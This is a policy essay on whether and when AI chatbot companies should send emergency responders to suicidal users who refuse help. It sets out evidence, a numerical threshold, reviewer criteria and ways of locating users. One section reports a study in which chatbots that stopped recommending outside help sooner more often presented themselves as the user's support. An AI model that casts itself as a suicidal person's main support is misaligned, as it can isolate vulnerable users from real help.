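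Suggesting a friend or relative may work better than suggesting a professional. Participants whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional. These findings are correlational, and chatbots may be more likely to suggest calling a friend to people who already have supportive friends.

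### After the user says no

Chatbots differ widely in what they do when a user declines help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

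Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, continuing through an average of only 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but rarely recommended outside help again. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

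A company's consent rule should therefore apply a refusal only to the offer the user refused. A user who declines to phone 988 may still agree to text a sister, and may answer differently in half an hour. The chatbots seemed to adjust somewhat to danger. Their odds of returning to the referral after the change of subject were about ten times higher when the user had disclosed an intention to act than when the user had only a passive wish to be dead, but they persisted through just 1.26 more refusals.

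The simulated user never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might. The researchers tested the underlying models without the instructions and safety software that a consumer app may add, so the apps may behave differently.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that companies deflect users in crisis with stock referrals mainly to protect themselves from liability. They propose modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with support. Such a chatbot would ask about risk, help the user write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line, and look for a next step the user would accept. It would still recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal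 covers adults and older adolescents, and leaves open whether a company should ever send emergency help itself.

Several of the article's authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide-prevention training. Microsoft could benefit from the legal safe harbour the article recommends, and LivingWorks from wider use of the helper model. The authors disclose these jobs. The article argues for the design without testing it. The results from Nepal and colleagues support its criticism of bare referrals, but they also point to a risk in the remedy, since a chatbot that keeps talking can become the user's main support. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, but her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people.

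### Does fear keep people silent?

Many Americans associate crisis lines with force. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) and NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026) report national polls that asked about similar worries:

| Worry about contacting 988 | Pew Charitable Trusts, April 2023 | NAMI/Ipsos, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police might come | 41% | 52% |
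| A forced trip to hospital | 40% | 48% |
| The call might not stay private | 37% | 49% |
| Ending up in jail | 23% | 42% |

Fear may have grown, but the two polls used different questions. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) asked for a yes or no about each worry, while respondents to the later poll rated how much each one concerned them. CBS News put the 2023 figure for police and hospital at around one in five, about half the share Pew reported.

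In 2023, people with mental-health problems worried more than others, with 56% concerned about police and 55% about hospital. But worry doesn't always stop people from calling. Pew found that 72% of adults would be likely to use 988 if they or somebody they knew needed help, so at least 13% must have been both worried about police and likely to use the line. In the 2026 poll, LGBTQ+ adults were more worried about police than other adults (69% against 49%) but were also about twice as likely to have contacted 988, and greater need could explain both differences.

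*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found that, in each of two American samples, about 37% of people who had been suicidal had kept it from their clinician. Fear of force was only part of the reason people withheld such things. More than 70% of those who had hidden suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault said they were embarrassed, and more than half didn't want to be judged or lectured. Shame would keep many people quiet even if clinicians couldn't send police.

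Fear can also make people leave things out when they do disclose. *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, describes a patient who told her therapist about her thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them, the detail a clinician or an AI company would most need to recognise an emergency. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% of people had turned to a chatbot partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. If chatbots start sending police, some of these people may stop telling chatbots too.

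Hospitalization has a less consistent effect on trust. Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance*, surveyed 62 patients during or after a psychiatric stay. Of these, 36% said the stay made them less likely to report thoughts of harming themselves, and 36% said it made them more likely. Patients whom police had helped bring in were more often in the second group. But the sample was small, most of the patients got on well with their psychiatrists, and 82% had agreed to go to hospital, so the survey is weak evidence about what happens after a visit that somebody has refused.

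### The argument for never overruling an adult

The argument has three premises:

1. **Autonomy.** Adults have the right to decide what happens to their own lives and bodies, which includes refusing help.
2. **Harm.** Sending help to somebody who has refused it often leaves them worse off.
3. **Trust.** If disclosure can bring police, people disclose less, and a service loses the chance to help them.

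From these it follows, on this view, that a company should never send help without consent.

The premise about autonomy could by itself support an absolute rule only if the refusal is the person's own choice. Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which overrides choices people make while confused, coerced or badly informed, from hard paternalism, which overrides choices they make with a clear head. A company can respect autonomy completely and still call an ambulance for a man too drunk to understand how many pills he has swallowed.

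The main evidence that overruling people harms them is the Allegheny County study by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that forced hospital stays raised the risk of death among patients whose cases were borderline. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer says the study should be retracted because of its flaws. Replying to a critical reader, Emanuel and colleagues agreed that effects almost certainly vary between places and that they had too little data to compare most subgroups. Even if the finding is right, it supports overruling people only rarely, and it can't show that a company should let somebody die of an overdose.

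An absolute rule against sending help without consent has one advantage for trust. Users who know that a company follows it can speak freely, without having to guess whether an emergency exception will apply to them. But an AI company can't fully keep that promise, because it doesn't control what police or crisis lines do.

Defenders of intervention reply that suicidal crises are often brief and can impair judgment. Emanuel and colleagues cite research finding that most people who die by suicide plan it only very briefly. If so, a refusal at midnight may not reflect what the person would want the next morning. But a short crisis may end before help arrives, especially if a mobile crisis team takes an hour. When the danger lasts only a few minutes, keeping the person talking and away from the means of suicide will often help more than sending someone.

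*Backed into a Corner*, a study of involuntary psychiatric treatment in British Columbia, also offers some evidence on impaired judgment. Some people said they would not have accepted care during their crisis but were later grateful for it, and one doubted they would have survived without it. Others described fear, trauma and being treated like criminals. The study could not establish whether the grateful patients had needed compulsion or would have done as well with more choice.

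*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful (2026)* argues that ordinary informed consent fails in a crisis because it assumes that people can weigh a tool's limitations rationally. This problem affects agreement as much as refusal. A frightened user who agrees to "emergency help" may not realise that the police could come.

If a company treats the wish to die as proof of impaired judgment, no suicidal person can validly refuse emergency help. The company should look for separate signs of impairment, such as intoxication, hallucinations or messages that stop making sense. Bias can still affect the decision. *Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care* suggests that providers' distrust of the people they serve encourages involuntary measures, and that this distrust is probably greater towards racial minorities, who are more often seen as dangerous.

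### Three cases

**An adult refuses help but has no plan.** A man writes that he has wanted to die for years, has no plan and doesn't want to talk to anyone else. The chatbot should not overrule him. Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), written for therapists, warns that neither a desire to die nor persistent suicidal thoughts is enough to show imminent risk, and that overreacting can make it unsafe for a client to confide again. The chatbot should keep talking with him, ask what has put him off getting help, and check later whether anything has changed.

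**An adult reports an attempt under way.** A woman writes that she has just taken a lethal dose and tells the chatbot not to call anyone. If the company has good reason to believe her and knows where she is, it should send medical help. The drug may already be affecting her judgment, and she would clearly benefit from an ambulance. The 911 centre may also send police, who could harm her, and other users could lose trust and keep quiet about an overdose. These risks don't justify a rule of never acting, because she would probably die without help, and many people who survive are glad that somebody intervened.

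**A terminally ill adult wants to choose when to die.** Suppose a man with a few months to live has discussed his death with his family for weeks. His wish is neither sudden nor obviously the result of impaired judgment, so the usual reasons for overriding a person's choice to die have little force. In Oregon, California and some other states, he could lawfully ask a doctor for life-ending medication if he had the capacity to make medical decisions. Talking about that option is not an emergency. The chatbot can discuss it, ask about pain and depression, and encourage him to speak to his doctor.

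The case is much harder if he writes that he is taking pills now. A chatbot can't confirm his diagnosis, his capacity or whether a doctor prescribed the drug. He may also feel that he is a burden, which was the most common reason people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey gave for turning to AI. If the company has only his words to go on, it should treat this as an attempt under way, because a wrong decision not to act is irreversible. If it has solid evidence of a lawful, medically supervised death, it should leave him alone. Under this rule, the company will sometimes send paramedics to someone who made a considered choice, which is a serious wrong to that person.

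### Consent given in advance

A person who is well can decide what should happen in a future crisis by naming a trusted contact or writing a psychiatric advance directive. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, found that the most prominent reason for staying silent was the wish to avoid hospital. It suggests that clinicians and patients should agree before a crisis on when hospital would be necessary.

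Such arrangements respect autonomy better than a guess made during the emergency, but many people at risk won't have them. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 40.1% said having nobody they trusted to talk to was a reason for using AI. More worryingly, 16.3% used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That 70% would be about 23 of the survey's 104 participants with such thoughts, or more than a fifth.

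People who do have friends may not want to involve them. Among participants, 62.4% gave not wanting to burden or worry somebody as a reason. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (Ghosh, Tack and colleagues, 2026) reports on online focus groups with 30 people aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some feared that loved ones they confided in would start watching them for warning signs in everyday life. A trusted contact who receives an alert from an AI company might do the same.

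Advance consent can also go out of date or be too vague. A user may have agreed that a company could alert their partner, then left that partner because of violence. Ticking a box about "sharing information in an emergency" is not clear consent to calling the police. A company should ask separately about contacting a friend, a mobile crisis team, an ambulance and the police, and remind users to review their answers.

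A chatbot also can't take an advance directive into account unless the user has shared it. Even then, a directive generally can't prevent an involuntary hold that state law allows, so a company mustn't promise that responders will follow it.

A user may withdraw consent during the crisis. An agreement to ignore one's own later objections is sometimes called a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and disregard his pleas. A company could let users choose, while well, whether a later refusal should cancel the plan. Unless the user has clearly chosen otherwise, withdrawal should take effect at once, and the company should then treat them like any other adult who refuses.

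### When the user is a child

Parents are normally the right people to tell about a child in serious danger. They can lock away medicines, stay in the room and take the child to a doctor. They also have legal responsibility for the child, which no friend or AI company has.

But young people may say less if they expect a report. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of participants cited confidentiality concerns as a reason for not telling their mental-health professional about suicidal thoughts. This was the most common of the main reasons given. A participant in *People in my life just play different roles*, a study of young adults who had self-harmed as teenagers, recalled telling friends enough to satisfy them but too little for anyone to report it.

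*Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) found that 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had told somebody about their suicidal thoughts. This probably overstates how open teenagers are in general, because telling somebody can lead to hospitalization.

The rule should depend on the minor's age. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same protections. If a 17-year-old has suicidal thoughts but no plan, a chatbot can give them time to tell a parent themselves and help them find the words. If a 13-year-old describes a plan for that night, the company should tell a safe parent quickly, even if the child objects. In both cases, the company should first tell the child what it will pass on, unless that would increase the danger. A short notice that leaves out the conversation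 avoids revealing the child's sexuality or other secrets.

Before notifying a parent, the chatbot should ask whether the child feels safe with the adults at home. California's Adam's Law makes an exception to parental notice when notice would endanger the child. A company can't rely on children to mention abuse unprompted. In the study of patients' silence, about 42% of the adults who had experienced abuse had hidden it from their clinician, and a child who depends on the abuser may find it even harder to speak. The linked parent may also be able to read the child's screen.

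If a child says that a parent is hurting them, the company should look for another safe adult to notify, such as the other parent, a grandparent or a school counsellor, and offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line or child-abuse hotline. Some teenagers may invent a danger to stop the company from notifying a parent. Notifying another responsible adult instead gives them less reason to lie than cancelling the notice would, and it still protects those who are telling the truth.

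Police are a poor substitute for a parent in most of these cases. *In their voices* (Rice, Tan and Li, 2021) reports that adolescents studied during involuntary psychiatric stays found it counterproductive when police had helped start the hold. Mad in America's *Involuntary Hospitalization Deters Youth from Seeking Mental Healthcare* describes research in which young people's experience of hospital as punitive affected their later trust.

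In one mental-health scheme, adolescents enrol beforehand and can then admit themselves for a short hospital stay when they feel they need it. In *The Idea of Not Having to Prove Anything*, teenagers said their willingness to use it depended on whether they trusted the staff. An AI company could similarly give teenagers some control by letting them name a second adult in advance, without showing that choice to the linked parent.

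None of this should delay an ambulance for a child who has already taken an overdose. If the child has said that a parent is violent, the company should pass that on to the 911 centre, so that the crew doesn't leave the child in that parent's care.

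## Setting the threshold for acting without consent

If an adult has refused help, a company should send it only when the deaths it can expect to prevent outweigh the harm it can expect to cause. With plausible numbers, this test usually justifies sending an ambulance to someone who has already taken an overdose, but seldom justifies sending police to someone who has described a plan without acting on it.

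### The rule in four numbers

The decision depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the person dies soon if nobody goes to them.
- **b** is the share of such deaths that sending help prevents.
- **h** is the average harm that a visit does to the person visited.
- **d** is the harm to other people who stop disclosing because such visits happen, averaged over the visits.

All the harms have to be in the same unit, which here is one death. An h of 0.001 means that visiting 1,000 people does as much harm as one death. Each visit then prevents p × b deaths and costs h + d, so:

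send help only if p × b > h + d

Dividing both sides by b gives the threshold for p:

threshold = (h + d) ÷ b

Suppose help saves half the people who would otherwise die (b = 0.5), h is 0.001 and d is 0.002. The threshold is then (0.001 + 0.002) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6%. If h and d add up to 0.05 instead, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%.

At the 0.6% threshold, the company visits about 333 people for each life it saves, and at the 10% threshold it visits 20. Anyone who thinks 333 visits are too many for one life must believe that a visit does more than 0.003 times as much harm as a death.

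Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model in which a doctor treats once the disease is likely enough that treating has a better expected result than waiting. A low success rate is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold treatment. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that an intervention can be worthwhile even if most of the people it reaches would not have died by suicide, as long as reaching them costs little.

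The chatbot keeps talking to the user even if nobody is sent, so p is the risk that remains after that conversation. In the 2016 study by Gould and colleagues, the danger fell enough during 39% of imminent-risk calls that nobody needed to be sent. If a chatbot did equally well with users who began with a 2% risk, p would be about 1.2%.

Second, "soon" means before the company has another good chance to act. If a user talks about next month, waiting does little harm and lets the company learn more, but if a user has swallowed pills, every minute of waiting lowers b.

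### What moves the threshold

Including killings by police barely changes the threshold. At the working figure of five per million calls, they add 0.000005 to h and raise the threshold from 0.6% to 0.601%. At the highest estimate, 28 per million, the threshold rises to 0.606%.

Hospital stays matter far more. In Allegheny County, an involuntary stay added about one percentage point to a borderline patient's risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. If a quarter of visits ended in such a stay, and all of those patients were borderline cases, the addition to h would be:

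0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025

That figure is 500 times the one for police shootings, and it raises the threshold from 0.6% to 1.1%. It leaves out fear, injury, lost work and the wrong of being overruled, which h should also include.

Lost trust can matter just as much. A d of 0.002 could mean that each visit leads 20 other people to hide their thoughts, and that each of them loses a 1-in-10,000 chance of being saved. If each visit led 200 people to hide their thoughts, d would be 0.02 and the threshold would be 4.2%. A reviewer can't estimate the effect of lost trust for one user, because it depends on what the public knows about the whole policy. The company has to choose d in advance and apply it to every case.

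### Which inputs have evidence

Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for p in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*. They followed 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. Staff asked about suicidal thoughts in the past month and rated them from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (suicidal intent with a plan). Within a week of the visit, 13 patients (0.07%) had died by suicide.

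Among the 3,776 patients who had at least thought about a method (3 or higher), seven died within the week, or 0.19%. That is less than a third of the 0.6% threshold, even though these people were in enough trouble to go to a psychiatric emergency department. About half were admitted straight away, which may have prevented some deaths. But the rate was similar among the 1,848 who were not admitted, four of whom died (0.22%).

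Recent suicidal behaviour was a stronger sign. Patients who had attempted suicide, or had begun or prepared for an attempt, had about six times the odds of dying within the week. The average risk was 0.07%, so six times the odds implies a risk of at most about 0.4%. With only 13 deaths, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Evidence on young callers to a Chinese crisis line supports the same conclusion. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports that 278 of the 1,656 callers whom researchers could follow carried out a suicidal act within a year. That averages about one in 300 each week, including acts that people survived. The risk was probably higher just after the call, and the callers whom researchers lost touch with were more likely to have reported strong intent.

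Nobody has measured the risk for chatbot users who, in a single conversation, describe an intention, a time and means within reach. Their risk could well be above 0.6%.

b is mostly a guess. A research project on the Veterans Crisis Line, which serves American veterans, set out to test whether emergency dispatch lowers the risk of suicide over the following year (*A Multi-Method Examination of Veteran Crisis Line Emergency Dispatches*). The results published so far that bear on the question concern care. Britton, Bohnert and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches*, studied 217,541 veterans and found that those who received a dispatch had higher odds of psychiatric hospitalisation. That could be a benefit or a harm, depending on whether the patient needed to be there.

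There is better evidence that b is well below 1. In the 988 Lifeline's data, responders failed to find the person in roughly one dispatch in seven. *Health-related outcomes among veterans identified as being at increased risk* (2023) found that about 63% of veterans for whom the crisis line called police or an ambulance were recorded as reaching a health facility, compared with 86% of those who agreed to make their own way. People who agree to go are easier to help, which explains part of the gap.

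The Allegheny result is the best single piece of evidence for estimating h, but it covers only borderline patients, not people who are clearly about to die. Expressing the harm of a night in handcuffs as a fraction of the harm of a death is a value judgment that no study can settle.

d is a guess. Surveys show that many people fear a forced response, but none measures how many would go quiet because an AI company had sent help to somebody else.

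Because these inputs are so uncertain, a company should check whether its decision would stay the same under different estimates. Sending an ambulance to a user with a 10% chance of dying is justified even when h + d is 0.05, provided that b is above 0.5. Sending police to a user with a 1% chance is justified at the low estimate of harm but not at the high one, and a company shouldn't overrule someone by relying on the low estimate alone.

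### A different threshold for each responder

A mobile crisis team, an ambulance and a police patrol do different amounts of good and harm, so each needs its own threshold. The values of b, h and d below are illustrative, chosen to fit what is known about each responder.

| Responder | h + d | b if the person has not acted | Threshold | b after an overdose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile crisis team, an hour away | 0.0015 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.05 | 3% |
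| Ambulance | 0.0025 | 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| Police | 0.008 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.2 | 4% |

A single 1% threshold for all responders would rule out sending a crisis team to somebody with a 0.7% risk, even though the team would do more good than harm, and would allow sending police to somebody with a 1.5% risk, where they would do more harm than good. Which responder has the lowest threshold also depends on the situation. Before the person acts, it is the crisis team, but after an overdose the team arrives too late to be much use.

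Ordinary medicine has the same pattern. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study of American primary care. For a prediction tool to justify its cost, 0.07% of the people it flagged had to be at risk of dying by suicide if the response was a safety plan and phone calls, and 0.2% for a course of therapy. The second threshold is about three times the first, although both responses are fairly gentle. These thresholds reflect money more than coercion, and they should not be compared directly with the weekly risks above.

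A company that calls 911 can't be sure which of the responses in the table it will get. If police accompany the ambulance on half of its calls, and the harm figure for police replaces the ambulance's on those calls, the average h + d is 0.00525. The threshold after an overdose then rises from 0.4% to 0.75%. The company should base its threshold on the crews that 911 centres actually send, if it can find this out.

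For a person who is more exposed to police force, h is higher. If h for a police visit were 0.009 instead of 0.003, with d still at 0.005, the threshold before an attempt would rise from 2% to 3.5%.

It is better for a company to set a high threshold for calling police for all users, and to rely on gentler responders wherever possible, than to set thresholds by race. Police use force disproportionately on Black people in crisis, but with race-based thresholds the company would have to guess each user's race, and Black users would wait longer for help in an emergency. The company can still take account of what the user has written, such as that officers have hurt them before, that they hope police will shoot them, or that they are hearing voices and may not follow orders.

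### Criteria a reviewer can check

A reviewer reading a conversation cannot tell whether p is 0.5% or 5%, so they need criteria they can check against the user's words.

| Criterion | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Says they are going to kill themselves | Wishes they didn't exist |
| Means at hand | Has the pills or gun within reach | Has read about a method |
| Timing | Tonight, or within a few hours | Some day, or after an event weeks away |
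| An act already begun | Has swallowed something that could kill them | Has written a note |
| Known location | Gave an address, or confirmed one | Internet connection suggests a city |
| Refusal of every lesser step | Turned down, or did not answer, a specific offer of each | Refused to phone 988 and got no other offer |
| Two trained reviewers agree | Each read the conversation and decided separately | One approved the other's decision |

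Before the user has begun an act that could kill them, all six other criteria should be met. Once they have done it, the first three no longer matter, because a person can die of an overdose they now regret. The system should then reduce the lesser steps to one quick offer, such as suggesting that the user call an ambulance themselves.

Some evidence supports choosing these signs. U.S. Medicine's *Small Set of Risk Factors Identified for Subsequent Veteran Suicide* covers a study of 269,374 risk evaluations of veterans, in which only a small subset of the answers, including suicidal thoughts and access to a firearm, was associated with later suicide. The evidence concerns suicide over a month or a year, so it doesn't show that the criteria can identify who will act tonight.

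Help sent to the wrong address saves nobody and may frighten a stranger. If the address has only a 50% chance of being right, b halves and the threshold doubles.

A lesser step has to reduce the danger that night. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes 654 callers whom the Lifeline referred to health care in 2006 and 2007. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. A user with pills at hand who agrees to see a therapist on Thursday has accepted something useful, but still has the pills that night.

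Consent must also be free of coercion, as the 988 Lifeline's guide requires. If a user agrees only after the chatbot tells them police are coming anyway, the company should record the case as dispatch without consent.

The second reviewer does a great deal to prevent mistaken visits. In the earlier illustration of a detector, one human reviewer kept 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. If a second reviewer of the same quality also had to agree, and made independent mistakes, the result would be:

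true cases = 1,485 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1,203

false cases = 800,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2,000

The share of correct decisions rises from 3% to about 38%, but another 134 people who will die are missed. The real improvement would be smaller, because both reviewers read the same words and would tend to be misled by the same ones. They should therefore decide before they see each other's answer.

### "Imminent and credible", or something looser

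OpenAI reports a threat to others when the risk is "imminent and credible". If applied to suicide, that standard would fall between two others a company might choose.

| Standard | Main error |
|---|---|
| An attempt is under way | Misses people who are about to act |
| Imminent and credible risk | Reviewers interpret it differently, and may wait for a clear statement that never comes |
| A serious safety concern | Sends responders to many people who would have lived |
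| Any wish to die | Sends responders to almost everyone who is honest about their thoughts |

A loose standard could have sent responders to all 3,776 patients in the Stockholm data who had thought about a method. If the visits had prevented half of the seven deaths, they would have saved three or four people. At the low estimate of harm, equivalent to 0.003 deaths per visit, they would also have done as much harm as 11 deaths.

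That standard would also have missed many of the people who died. Bjureberg and colleagues estimated that a score of 3 or higher identified only 56.5% of those who died within the week. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* similarly reports that nearly half of the patients who later die by suicide had been classified as low risk, while up to 99.8% of those classified as high risk don't die in the near future. Loosening the standard catches some of the missed cases but leads to far more visits.

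Vague or missing standards can also produce too little action. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight crisis centres, from before the Lifeline had a national policy on imminent risk. Counsellors began an emergency rescue in only 37.9% of the cases where callers had done something to kill themselves just before calling. In the 2012 data, collected as the national policy was coming into use, emergency services went to about 78% of callers with an attempt in progress. The two studies covered different callers and defined the cases differently, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

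OpenAI's standard is easier to defend for threats to others, because the possible victim has not refused help. But the Tumbler Ridge case showed the risk of waiting for imminent danger after a ban has ended the conversation.

For suicide, "imminent and credible" is the right general standard if the company defines it by the criteria above. Without those criteria, reviewers would rely mostly on instinct.

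### What the software does and what people do

A human should review the case before an AI calls for help, although some would let the AI decide alone because a person who has taken an overdose may not have minutes to spare. Before human review, the detector in the earlier illustration was correct for 0.19% of the people it flagged. Even if instant help saved everyone it flagged correctly, the benefit would be 0.0019 per visit, less than the low estimate of harm, 0.003.

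After one human review, 3% of the remaining flags were correct. Even if the delay halved b from 0.5 to 0.25, the benefit would be 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, still well above the harm. For the average flag, avoiding a mistaken visit matters more than the minutes lost to review.

The case for automation is much stronger when a user reports an overdose and gives an address, since p is then far higher than for the average flag. But if software called 911 on that basis, a malicious person could send police to an enemy's home by typing a few sentences and the enemy's address. A human can check whether the story fits the rest of the conversation, and this need not take long if such cases go to the front of the queue.

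The software should immediately do everything that doesn't require overruling the user. It can ask whether the person has taken anything, urge them to call 911, offer to connect them to a counsellor, ask where they are and keep them talking. It can also show the reviewers the messages that suggest danger and any that suggest otherwise. The reviewers decide whether to send help. If the user reports an act under way and a second reviewer doesn't answer within two minutes, the first should be able to decide alone.

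The Veterans Crisis Line usefully divides the work between two employees. According to VA OIG's *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026), the responder talking to the veteran judges whether the risk is imminent. A social service assistant then contacts the local emergency services and follows the case until it is resolved, so the responder can keep talking to the veteran. However, only the responder judges the risk, so the arrangement does not provide the independent second opinion proposed here.

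The line's dispatch figures also indicate how many staff this takes. The line arranged 60,551 emergency dispatches in the year to September 2025, or about 1,160 a week. The detector with two reviewers would produce about 3,200 cases a week, nearly three times as many, though from users all over the world.

*Analysis of veterans crisis line data* (2023) found that dispatches by the line were most common on weekends, in the evenings and on two public holidays. VA OIG found that the line had too few assistants on weekends because it set their number as a fixed ratio to responders rather than by the assistants' own workload. Staff knew of no case where this delayed help. An AI company should still schedule reviewers for the hours when people are in danger, which are unlikely to be office hours.

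### Can anyone weigh lives like this?

Many people will object that a death and a frightening visit can't be measured on one scale, and they are partly right. Choosing a value for h involves a moral judgment that isn't visible in the number, and adding up the harms obscures who bears them. The policy benefits people who would otherwise have died, but it also harms many who would have survived without it.

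But every policy involves this trade-off, even if nobody writes it down. A company that never sends help acts as if no realistic p is high enough, and one that calls police about every suicidal user acts as if h and d are close to zero. Writing the numbers down lets other people dispute them. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that patients and clinicians weigh the two kinds of error differently. A company should therefore ask people who have been suicidal, including some whom police have visited, how much harm they think a visit does.

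The rule also shouldn't be the only test, because a person's refusal deserves respect even when overruling it would produce a slightly better overall outcome. For that reason, the criteria require the company to try every lesser step first, and a result just over the threshold should not be enough to justify acting without consent.

Others think a company should never make the decision, because its reviewers have not met the user, it must consider lawsuits and its reputation, and it won't be there when the police arrive. Leigh and colleagues go further and call for an end to all interventions without consent, by anyone. The interviews in *Collaboration and consent in decisions to initiate emergency dispatches for suicide risk* partly support their concern. Veterans who had called for emotional support were surprised to get a risk assessment and then a dispatch, although the line's responders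 said they aimed for consent.

These are good reasons to keep the power to act without consent narrow, but weaker reasons to have no such power. If a company knows a user's address and reads that they have taken an overdose, it must either tell somebody or risk letting them die. Handing the decision to a crisis counsellor is often sensible, but the company must still decide when to do so.

The objection is much stronger when the user has not acted yet, because p and b are then both guesses. A company with no trained reviewers on duty should call for emergency help without consent only when an attempt is under way, and should have a crisis line make that judgment if it can.

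### A borderline conversation

Just before midnight on a Sunday, a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill himself once his flatmate is asleep. He has pills on his desk. The chatbot asks whether he has taken any, and he says no. His address is in a letter to his landlord that he asked the chatbot to edit that afternoon, and he confirms that he is at home.

He won't call or text 988, because the last time he did, officers handcuffed him and took him to hospital. He doesn't want his sister to know. When the chatbot asks whether he would give the pills to his flatmate, he writes that he might.

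Two reviewers read the conversation separately. Both find intent, means, timing and a known location, but no sign that the user has begun to act. One less drastic step is also still available, so the case does not meet the criteria for acting without consent.

Suppose his chance of dying that night is 2%. Based on the figures in the table of responders, the benefit of sending police would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, equal to their usual cost. His last encounter with them suggests a higher h, and if it is three times the usual figure, the cost rises to 0.014, which is more than the benefit. A mobile crisis team would easily pass the test, but the local one doesn't work on Sunday nights.

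An ambulance alone would bring a benefit of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and a harm of 0.0025. But if there is an even chance that the 911 centre also sends police, the average harm to him is about 0.008. That exceeds the benefit, so calling an ambulance isn't justified either.

The reviewers decide not to send anyone yet. The chatbot asks him to take the pills to his flatmate now, while the flatmate is still awake, and to write back when he has done it. The reviewers keep following the conversation and set a ten-minute limit.

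If he writes that he has swallowed the pills, they will send an ambulance immediately and tell him so. If he refuses this last step or doesn't reply within the ten minutes, they will have to judge the risk again. If they put it at 5%, the benefit of sending even police would be 0.02, more than the harm of 0.014, and they should call 911.

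## Choosing whom to contact and what to tell them

An AI company can ask for an ambulance or a mobile crisis team, but it can't guarantee that police will stay away. It has more control over how early it learns the user's location, whom it contacts first and what it tells them.

Suppose the man with the pills on his desk lives in Ohio and the reviewers work in San Francisco. At 12:14 a.m. his time, he writes that he has swallowed the pills. The reviewers decide to send an ambulance and now have to get it to his door.

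### Finding the person

A company has four main ways to locate a user:

| Source | What it can give | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | A billing address or phone number | The address may be old, and a free account may have only an email address |
| IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | The internet provider and a rough area | Masking software or a mobile network can put the user in the wrong city |
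| Device location | A position on a map | The user has to allow it, and it doesn't give a flat number |
| Asking the user | The full address, the floor and whether the door is locked | The user may refuse, lie or pass out |

Asking users where they are works best, and the chatbot should ask while they are still willing to talk. The man in Ohio confirmed he was at home before taking anything, so the reviewers don't have to search for him.

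An IP address reveals a home address only if the internet provider matches it to a customer. The provider has no duty to do that for an AI company, but a 911 centre or police force can make an emergency request. A company that wants only an ambulance may therefore have to involve police to find the user.

Most of these problems disappear if the user calls 911 from their own phone, because the call goes to a local centre with location data and a callback number. In the Police1 column, the former dispatcher suggests putting a one-tap call button in the chat. The chatbot could then help the user confirm their address, explain what the dispatcher will ask, and show short prompts during the call.

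### What 988 knows about a caller's location

Calling 988 would not give the company the man's address either. The 988 Lifeline began routing calls by approximate location in September 2024. Before that, it routed them by the phone number's area code and next three digits, so people who had moved could reach a centre in their old state.

The newer method is called georouting. According to GAO, the federal rule requires phone companies to make the location data too coarse to identify the cell tower that handled the call. The data can therefore be used to choose a nearby crisis centre, but it is too imprecise for sending an ambulance. The three national carriers already send it, and smaller ones have until 14 December 2026 to start.

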